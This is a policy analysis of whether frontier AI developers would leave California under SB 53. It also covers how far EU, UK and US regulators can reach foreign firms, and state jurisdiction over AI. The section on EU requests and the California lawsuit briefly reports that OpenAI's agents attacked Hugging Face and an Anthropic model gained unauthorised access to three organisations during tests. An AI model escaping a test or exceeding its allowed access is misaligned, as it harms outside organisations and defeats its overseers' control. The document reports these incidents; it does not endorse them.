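Elon Musk has moved several company headquarters from California to Texas, but the reasons he gave had nothing to do with AI. Tesla moved to Austin in 2021, when he was frustrated with pandemic lockdowns, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2024, he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would also move to Texas. InnovationMap reports that he called a new California law the "final straw". The law stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a change in their child's gender identification.

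Musk probably had other reasons too. He already lived in Texas, which has no personal income tax, and SpaceX had a launch site there. X had a separate reason to give up its San Francisco office, because its landlord had sued it over allegedly unpaid rent (Fortune, 2024), though the landlord later dropped the case. Musk, the AI executive best known for leaving California, also publicly supported SB 1047, the state's AI bill, that August.

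Much of the work stayed in California. Tesla kept an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Three weeks after Musk's announcement, X's chief executive told the San Francisco staff that they would move to San Jose and Palo Alto, and her memo didn't mention Texas. By September 2024, some of them were going to an office X shared with xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Fortune (2024).

SpaceX made Starbase, in south Texas, its legal home. But *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company still had more than 6,000 employees in Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, and had recently bought a six-acre site there for $22 million. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists the same telephone number for Starbase and Hawthorne.

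In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, so a frontier developer now belongs to a Texas corporation. xAI's main AI researchers are still in Palo Alto, where its offices have grown to nearly 200,000 square feet. SpaceX told investors that it bases them there to attract and keep the best researchers. Musk dislikes California's government and could move them to SpaceX's Texas headquarters, so his choice to keep them in Palo Alto is fairly good evidence that such researchers are hard to hire elsewhere. Because they work in California, the state can still question xAI's staff and inspect its offices, even though the parent company is in Texas.

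### Businesses leaving California in general

Every year since 2014, more companies have left California than moved there. In 2023, the latest year available, 533 more left than entered, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by the Los Angeles Times.

New companies have more than made up for this. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) found that 23,800 companies started in the state between 2011 and 2021, far more than moved in or out. That is about 2,200 a year, or four times the net loss in 2023. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and may define a company differently. It also leaves out companies that closed, and it counts every company equally, so losing Anthropic would change the total by only one.

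PPIC also found that companies leaving California tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. Because the two often go together, it is hard to know which one attracted them. Digital Brands Group, a clothing company, moved from a city near Los Angeles to a suburb of Austin in 2026. It now pays the same rent for 70,000 square feet as it did for 42,000, and its payroll and sales taxes are lower. Its new line of college clothing also sells best in the Southeast. Its chief executive called the decision easy maths and explained it without mentioning regulation.

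A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would have better choices than Texas. A second PPIC study counted words such as "shall" and "prohibited" in state rules and found that the average business in California faced about 3,700 constraints, the most in the country. The national median was 1,400. Texas came fourth, with about 2,900, so a business moving there from California would escape only about a fifth of the constraints. Such counts give a trivial form the same weight as a costly ban. The two states differ more clearly on taxes. The Tax Foundation, a research group, ranks Texas seventh among the states for tax competitiveness and California 48th.

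### What happened in other industries

Economists have studied regulatory flight most closely in polluting industries. If strict rules push factories abroad, a country should import more of the goods that have become expensive to make at home. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor tested this in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), using 130 American manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. A 1% increase in those costs went with a 0.4% increase in net imports from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the effect of regulation equaled about a tenth of the total growth in trade.

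Researchers can easily miss this effect. If the dirtiest factories in an industry close, the average cost of pollution control falls among those that remain, so imports can rise while costs appear to fall. Levinson and Taylor had to correct for this. Researchers studying AI companies could make the same mistake by surveying only those that stayed in California and concluding that its laws cost little to comply with.

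Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) is closer to a US state's position because it compares places within one country. Under federal law, polluting factories faced stricter rules in counties that missed air-quality standards. Between 1972 and 1987, these counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries, relative to counties that met the standards. This comparison counts a job that moved from a strict county to a lenient one twice, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second, so the loss to the whole country was smaller. But a governor would still care about jobs that moved to other states.

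*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the literature and concludes that ambitious environmental rules can have small but measurable adverse effects on trade, jobs, productivity and factory location in the short run. These effects are concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and they are small compared with general trends in where production takes place.

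The effects are small partly because the industries with the most to gain from leaving often find it hardest to leave. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that pollution control was a small part of total costs in most industries, and that the industries with the highest control costs were the least mobile.

Banks can move money much more easily than manufacturers can move factories. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma examined lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They found strong evidence that banks shifted funds towards countries with fewer banking rules. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Weak legal protections may also discourage an AI company from moving to a badly governed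 country, but they wouldn't discourage a move from California to Texas.

Regulation can also change where new companies get funding, even if no existing company moves. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. Relative to the American figures, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These are short-run effects, and some investors may have waited to see how regulators would apply the law.

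This result counts somewhat against Wiener's reply to OpenAI. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe, so a company can't escape it by moving to America unless it gives up its European customers. Investment still fell in Europe compared with America, perhaps because young American companies can put off selling to Europeans, while European ones need those customers from the start. SB 53 should affect new companies much less, since few of them train models with more than 10^26 operations.

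### How frontier developers compare

These studies suggest several conditions that make companies more likely to leave. Frontier developers already meet some of these conditions and could meet more under a stricter law.

| Condition that makes flight more likely | Where it appeared | Frontier developers under SB 53 | Under a much stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying costs a lot | Heavily polluting industries | No: about 0.015% of Anthropic's yearly revenue | Yes, if the state regularly halted training |
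| The activity is easy to move | Bank lending | Partly: computing is, research teams aren't | Partly, unless AI replaces most of the researchers |
| A company can keep its customers after moving | Factories that export to their old market | Yes: customers use the models over the internet | Yes |
| Other places have reliable courts | Bank lending | Yes: other US states and Britain do | Yes |
| Moving ends the legal duty | Factories leaving strict counties | No: the act covers anyone who has trained a frontier model | Depends on how legislators write the law |

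The last row shows the biggest difference from the polluting industries. A factory that moved out of a strict county escaped the stricter rules and could still sell its goods there. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin still has to comply with SB 53. It would have more to gain from moving if a new law applied only to research done in California, because it could then do that research in Texas and still sell the resulting model in California.

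### Why departures are hard to interpret

Companies have reasons to exaggerate how likely they are to leave, since the threat alone may get a bill weakened. A company that does intend to move may say nothing until it has found offices and persuaded its staff. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of whether a company will leave. Leases are better evidence because they cost money, but they are slow to change and mainly show what a company expected when it signed.

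Companies that leave often name one reason when they had several. Musk blamed a law about schools, but he also had personal, tax and business ties to Texas. An executive may blame regulation because it sounds better than admitting that the new state offered a subsidy, or may keep quiet about regulation to stay on good terms with officials. PPIC's finding about taxes and rules has a similar weakness, since it shows what the destinations have in common but not what any one company wanted.

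A company can also move its headquarters without moving much of its work, as Tesla and X did. It would be easier to miss a laboratory that kept its San Francisco headquarters but did its most dangerous experiments in London, because it wouldn't appear in any count of departures. Job advertisements and the locations of new research teams would be better evidence of where the work is done than the address on a company's filings.

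Counts of departures also miss founders who start a company in Seattle because they dislike California's rules. To detect them, researchers would have to compare California's share of new AI laboratories before and after SB 53, as Jia, Jin and Wagman did in a similar comparison for investment. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the companies that now dominate the field chose California long before it existed. Even a large fall in California's share might take several years to show up.

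There are also very few frontier developers to observe. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had an independent 20% chance of leaving California each year. The chance that none of them left in 2026 would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. A year without departures therefore can't rule out a fairly high risk of leaving, though Anthropic's risk is probably below 20% because of its 13-year lease.

Legislators can't use the absence of departures to judge whether moving is very hard or fairly easy, mainly because SB 53 costs so little to obey. In the worked example, moving cost Anthropic about a hundred times as much as complying. The company would have had reason to stay even if moving had cost only a fiftieth of the assumed amount.

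The cap on recursive self-improvement that California's panel proposed in November 2026 would be a much better test. If the cap applied only to research in California, a developer could move that research and leave everything else in place. The offices it leased in 2026 would then be a poor guide to whether it would move the research.

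## Do rules aimed at sellers abroad change what they do?

Foreign companies usually obey a large market's rules if they have sales, staff or property there to lose, though many change only what they offer in that market. OpenAI altered ChatGPT within a month to satisfy an Italian regulator. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company with nothing in Europe to seize, has ignored fines of about €90 million. The leading American AI developers want European customers and mostly have European offices, so they have good reason to obey European rules, but a developer with neither can ignore most of a foreign regulator's orders.

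### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The California effect, as David Vogel described it, began with cars. California limited exhaust emissions in the 1960s, before the federal government did. Congress then let the state keep stricter limits than the rest of the country and, from 1977, let other states copy them.

For years, many carmakers sold a "California" version and a "49-state" version of the same model instead of building every car to California's standard. The stricter limits spread largely because other states adopted them and Congress tightened the national ones in 1990. Vogel also noted that German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for American buyers, came to support stricter rules in Europe.

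A rule can therefore spread in two ways. Companies may follow it in places that don't require it, which lawyers call a de facto effect, or other governments may copy it, which is a de jure effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. She gave five conditions for the de facto kind:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
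- The government has the staff and powers to write good rules and punish those who break them.
- Its rules are stricter than other governments' rules.
- The people the rules protect can't easily buy elsewhere. (Shoppers stay put, for example, but money can move.)
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

For years, cars failed the last of these.

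### Do frontier models meet Bradford's conditions?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) built on Bradford's work to predict how far the EU's planned AI rules would spread. In their account, a company facing a new EU rule decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company does both.

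The EU's market is large enough that a developer would probably keep selling there. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output. If it also accounted for a sixth of Anthropic's sales, the company would earn about $1.7 billion a year there at the revenue and margin in the worked example, slightly more than the $1.4 billion assumed for California.

EU residents are unlikely to move abroad to get a better chatbot. Business customers have more options. A bank, for example, could run its AI tools from an office in London or New York. The EU's rules are also stricter than American ones. They presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it and reduce the risks.

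The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The GDPR is a discouraging precedent. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved (cited in Siegmann and Anderljung).

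The last condition depends on how early in a model's development the European version has to differ. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early or late "forking". Tesla forked late when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork, such as training on different data, requires building a second product.

An early fork of a frontier model is extremely expensive. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 3 × 10^27 operations would cost $4.2 billion to $6.3 billion, so training a second model for Europe would cost more than two years of the assumed European profit. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, so their argument against early forks has become much stronger since 2022. But a run of 10^26 operations would cost at most $210 million. A developer could afford a separate European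 model of that size, or offer Europeans an older one.

| What the rule concerns | When a European version would have to differ | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Which copyrighted works a developer may train on | Before training | One dataset for all markets, or no European release |
| Protecting the weights from theft | At no point, because a thief could use a copy from any market | One standard everywhere |
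| Testing for dangerous capabilities | After training, but one set of tests serves every market | One standard everywhere |
| Which requests the model refuses | During fine-tuning | Usually one version, though a second is affordable |
| Privacy notices, age checks and labels | In the app | A European version |

Safety duties like those in SB 53 fall mostly in the rows where one standard is cheaper. This supports Brookings' expectation that developers won't keep different safety practices for different states. Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, an opinion piece against an earlier Californian bill, presents a similar conclusion as a warning, arguing that a developer usually can't simply take the development of a large language model out of one state. But even with a single training run, a developer can choose where to release the model and with which features.

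Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect from only parts of the EU's AI rules, such as those on medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought there might also be one for general-purpose models, but the draft they studied had no rules specific to them. Alex Engler of Brookings predicted a limited Brussels effect the same year, mainly for online platforms that would have to change their underlying algorithms. In 2024, the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued that the EU had written the law much like a product-safety rule, so countries that copied it could also copy its weak protection of fundamental rights.

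### Whom the EU AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). A developer that moved from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi would have the same duties under the Act.

The EU AI Act's obligations still depend on access to the EU market, which leaves a gap that SB 53 mostly avoids. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. A developer that kept its best model internal might therefore have no obligations under the Act for that model. But this isn't certain, because the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used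 an internal model to write code, the Commission could argue that this provision applied.

Before a foreign developer releases a model in the EU, it has to appoint a representative there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the Commission's questions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the Commission's AI Office. Developers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty gives officials somebody local to question, but it doesn't give them access to the developer's money, and a company that intends to ignore the Act can also refuse to appoint a representative.

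Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue, or 2,000 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

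A fine that large can make defying the law more expensive than obeying it. If obeying the EU's rules costs $10 million a year, the amount assumed for SB 53, even a 1% chance of the maximum fine has a higher expected cost, at $20 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but a 5% chance of a fine one-tenth that size would have an expected cost of $10 million, equal to the cost of complying.

### Who signed the code of practice

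Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help developers comply with the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code can more easily prove that it obeys the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have to prove it by other means.

| Response | Companies |
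|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | All Chinese developers |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories. Meta said Europe was "heading down the wrong path" and that the code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed.

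xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code and rejected the copyright chapter. This fits the argument about early forks, since copyright rules can change what a developer trains on, while most of the safety chapter covers tests and plans that the large laboratories say they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the signatures are only weak evidence that the EU changed anyone's safety practices.

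### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, although the Commission didn't name them.

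In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The requests concerned the incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office first reviewed documents the two companies had supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient.

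Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply to tests but does apply once a model escapes from one and affects the EU market.

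That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in the text, and a court may have to decide. Article 2 makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI could reply that it had planned a test in a closed environment. The Commission has a better argument if the developer already sells related models in Europe, because it can ask how the company manages risk across all of them.

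The Commission has threatened much stronger measures. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The requests haven't yet led to any publicly known fine. So far, the Act has made the companies answer questions about models they hadn't released, which is more than one might have expected from a law triggered by sales.

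### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI's response to Italy in 2023 shows how fast a developer can act when it might lose a market. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no clear legal basis for training on it and no way to keep young children off ChatGPT. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then the company had:

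- published a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- given Europeans a form to object to that use;
- asked Italian users to confirm their age;
- offered a way to request the deletion of false information about a person.

OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time and earned very little in Italy. When the authority fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI complained that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period, which would put that revenue below €1 million. With so little current revenue at stake, OpenAI probably cared more about future sales and the risk that France, Germany and other countries would follow Italy.

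OpenAI made all of these changes to the product after its models were trained. It added notices, forms and an age question, and didn't retrain the models. The case is good evidence that a regulator abroad can change how a company offers a product, but it is little evidence of whether one could change how a company trains a model.

### Products that reached Europe late

Some companies have kept AI products out of the EU, usually for months rather than permanently.

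| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in 180 countries | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI, an assistant | April 2024, in over a dozen countries | March 2025 | Training on Europeans' public posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules on opening Apple's systems to rivals |
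| Meta's Llama models that can read images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excludes companies and people based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, in Meta's words |

Privacy and competition law caused these delays, so they don't show how companies will respond to rules on catastrophic risk. Some of the companies were also in a public argument with the EU and had a reason to let European customers blame it for the delays. Still, the delays show that a developer can withdraw partially from a market, by postponing a release or leaving out a feature, and give up only a few months' sales.

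Meta's assistant arrived in Europe with fewer features than the American version, and Meta said it hadn't trained the underlying model on data from its European users. This was close to splitting the product by region early in development. Meta could do this because European posts were a small part of what it might train on. If a regulator had objected to most of the training data, Meta would probably have stayed out of Europe for longer.

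Meta's licence for some Llama models excludes European companies, but this mainly deters businesses that worry about lawsuits. Because Meta published the weights, someone in Berlin can still download a copy from another user.

### Companies that ignored the fines

Clearview AI, based in New York, sells software that identifies people by comparing their faces with billions of photographs it copied from the internet. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had ignored its first order. Clearview says that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. None of the regulators has announced collecting the money.

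Illinois had more success with Clearview than European regulators did. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under the state's biometric data law. It agreed to stop selling its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the United States, and to stop selling to Illinois police and other state bodies for five years. Illinois had two advantages that European regulators lacked. Clearview had customers in the state, and courts in New York would generally have to honour a civil judgment from an Illinois court. A US state can therefore have more power over a company in another state than a foreign government has, subject to the constitutional limits on state regulation.

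Britain has had a similar problem with its Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect children and remove illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 and another £520,000 in March 2026, most of it for having no age checks. 4chan refused to pay, citing its right to free speech under the US Constitution.

4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington. A judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* reports that the judge said 4chan was trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Ofcom's win was narrow, because 4chan could still ask an American court for protection if Ofcom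 tried to collect.

Ofcom would probably lose that case. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's remarks that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and needn't enforce foreign penalties. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, so his claim of victory is partisan, but Ofcom's chief executive has admitted that it may at some point be unable to recover such money.

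By October 2026, companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to figures relayed by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*.

Unpaid fines don't prove that a law has failed. One pornography site introduced age checks and was still liable for a £730,000 fine (Ofcom, 2026). Another blocked British visitors after Ofcom began enforcement, which also kept British children from reaching it directly. Meta, X and TikTok have large businesses in Britain and can't dismiss a demand from Ofcom. They challenged its demands for data in a British court and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

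According to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*, if a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. If it doesn't, Ofcom has to find assets or people abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the judgment. Ofcom can also ask a British court to make internet providers block a site that is still breaking its safety duties, but it can't do this just because a fine is unpaid.

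Blocking a country's users protects them much better from harmful websites than from dangerous AI. Most British children can no longer see a pornography site once it blocks British visitors. An AI developer that blocks European customers keeps its product away from them, but its model could still escape from a test abroad and attack a company in Paris, or help somebody elsewhere make a weapon.

### How the United States caught Binance

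Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, spent years avoiding a fixed base. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017 and soon moved it to Japan, then announced a move to Malta. He later claimed it had no headquarters.

This delayed American enforcement but didn't prevent it. Binance had many American customers, including large traders who provided much of its business, and it needed partners with access to the American financial system. In November 2023, the company pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transfers and sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, accept outside monitors and leave the American market completely. Zhao had been living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty as well and later served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in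 October 2025.

The Binance case is evidence against the idea that a company can escape regulation just by having no address, because Binance couldn't give up American customers and American money. But the United States took six years to catch Binance, which got very rich in the meantime. A delay that long would be much worse for frontier AI, where open-weight developers follow the leaders by months. The United States also used federal criminal law and its influence over the world's banks, and California has neither.

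### DeepSeek and weights that nobody can recall

Foreign regulators have far less leverage over DeepSeek. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

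DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy. So even DeepSeek will adapt a finished product for a market it wants.

Removing DeepSeek's app from an app store doesn't remove its models from the computers of people who have downloaded them. DeepSeek published its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, soon offered it to their customers. A regulator could tell those companies to stop, since they have offices and property nearly everywhere, but it would still have to find everyone else who had a copy.

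The EU's rules may not fully cover DeepSeek's best models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took slightly less than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below that level as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. DeepSeek would then have to appoint a representative despite the Act's exemptions for open-source models, but it might not comply.

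A regulator can put more pressure on the companies between such a developer and its users. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make fake nude images of people without their consent. Many such apps come from small, obscure companies, so the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how they stop the apps from spreading, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Those three companies have a lot of business to lose in Europe.

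### What gives a regulator power over a foreign company

The cases differ mainly in what the company stood to lose and whether another government would help the regulator.

| Case | Sales the company wanted | Staff or assets within reach | Help from courts elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy | Yes, mostly future ones | None | Not needed | Changed its service in a month |
| Meta, X and TikTok in Britain | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Fought in court and lost |
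| Binance in the United States | Yes | Some | Not needed | Paid $4.3 billion after six years |
| Clearview in Illinois | Yes | Few | Likely, from other states | Accepted limits on its sales |
| Clearview in the EU | No, by its own account | None | None so far | No known payment |
| 4chan in Britain | Not enough to obey | None | Unlikely | Refused to pay |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Not enough to obey | None | None | Lost its place in the app stores |

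Each company that gave way had customers it didn't want to lose. Assets mattered most when a regulator tried to collect money. A regulator with no hold over a company's customers or assets could only restrict access in its own territory. The table probably exaggerates how often companies defy foreign rules, because it is a selection of well-known disputes and a company that quietly obeys rarely makes the news. Byrne says that only four of about 200 American platforms that received orders from Ofcom refused, all four of them his clients.

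Regulators can't count on help from foreign governments, and the United States may start to obstruct them. The GRANITE Act bills in both houses of Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators that try to censor them. The bills concern speech, but a developer might argue that a chatbot's answers are speech too.

California has a much stronger position against OpenAI and Anthropic than Britain has against 4chan, because both companies have their headquarters, many of their staff and much of their business in the state. California's best chance against a developer like DeepSeek would be to act through companies that distribute the model. Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, are also based in California. But SB 53 doesn't give the state power to make them remove an app, so California would need a new law.

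## Will the courts, the president and Congress let a US state regulate frontier AI?

California can regulate a developer based in San Francisco without much legal risk if its rules are as light as SB 53's. It would have a harder time regulating a developer that had moved to Texas, especially over models never released to Californians. President Trump has pressed states to drop their AI laws, but only a court or Congress can override one, and neither seems to have overridden SB 53 as of early December 2026.

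### Which courts have power over a developer

A court needs power over a company, called personal jurisdiction, before it can order the company to do anything. This power depends on the company's ties to the state, regardless of a statute's stated scope.

A company can be sued on any claim in a state where it is "at home". In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court said this normally means the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco, so courts in Delaware and California can hear a case about a model either company trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

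In other states, a court can usually hear only claims connected with the company's business there, but the connection can be fairly loose. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford faced lawsuits over crashes in Montana and Minnesota involving cars it had first sold elsewhere. Ford argued that its business in those states hadn't caused the crashes. The Supreme Court let the cases go ahead anyway because the claims related to Ford's business of advertising, selling and repairing the same models there.

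Online companies don't get much more protection. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian said that Shopify, a Canadian payments company, had put tracking software on his phone while he bought clothes from an online shop. Shopify replied that it treated Californians like everybody else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided 10 to 1 that a company doesn't have to single out California before people can sue it there. It was enough that Shopify had allegedly taken data from a phone it knew was in the state.

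A state can also ask companies to consent more broadly to being sued there. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Pennsylvania law that treats a company's registration to do business in the state as consent to any lawsuit there. California has no such law. Its legislature could pass one, but Justice Alito, who cast the fifth vote in *Mallory*, suggested that such laws might unconstitutionally burden interstate trade.

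A developer in Austin with paying customers in Los Angeles would therefore struggle to keep a dispute about its chatbot out of California's courts. The developer would have a better chance if California sued over a model used only internally, because the state would have to connect that model with the company's business in California, perhaps by showing that the model had written the chatbot's code.

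### What California presumes about its own laws

Even a court with jurisdiction over the developer might decide that a California statute doesn't cover what the developer did outside the state, because California's courts presume that state laws apply only within the state. A statute's words, purpose or history can overcome this presumption.

The leading case, *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), was about overtime pay. Oracle, then headquartered in California, employed instructors who lived in Arizona and Colorado and sometimes worked in California. The California Supreme Court held that state overtime law covered full days they worked in California. But it rejected a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law for work done entirely in other states. Oracle's decision at headquarters not to pay them overtime didn't change the result, because the unlawful act was the failure to pay, which happened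 elsewhere.

This matters for California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which relies partly on the same Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI could argue that the damage happened on other people's servers outside California. The state has a good answer, because it is suing over conduct at the company. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI ran its tests without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If managers in San Francisco did those things, the unlawful acts took place in California.

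A developer that had moved to Texas could use *Sullivan* more effectively. If its staff in Austin lost control of a model and didn't tell California, the state would argue that the developer broke the law by failing to send a report to Sacramento, and that SB 53's purpose is to prevent disasters that could reach Californians from anywhere. The developer would argue that everything the law covers took place in Texas. SB 53 has no provision on location, so a judge could reasonably rule for either side.

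### Three objections under the dormant Commerce Clause

The dormant Commerce Clause limits how far states can interfere with trade between them, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. A developer could use it to object to SB 53 on three grounds.

It could argue that the law discriminates against companies from other states. This is the easiest way to defeat a state law, but the least promising one here. SB 53 applies the same duties to everyone, and local companies bear much of the cost because so many frontier developers are Californian.

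It could argue that the law is extraterritorial, meaning that California is controlling business in other states.

Or it could ask for the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even an evenhanded law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, though the grower could do so more efficiently elsewhere, and the Supreme Court struck the order down. California would probably lose for the same reason if it tried to stop regulatory flight by requiring developers to keep their research in the state. OpenAI's promise about its headquarters avoids this problem because the company agreed to it.

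### The pork case

The most important recent decision is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, who argued that California was in effect deciding how Iowa farmers raise pigs.

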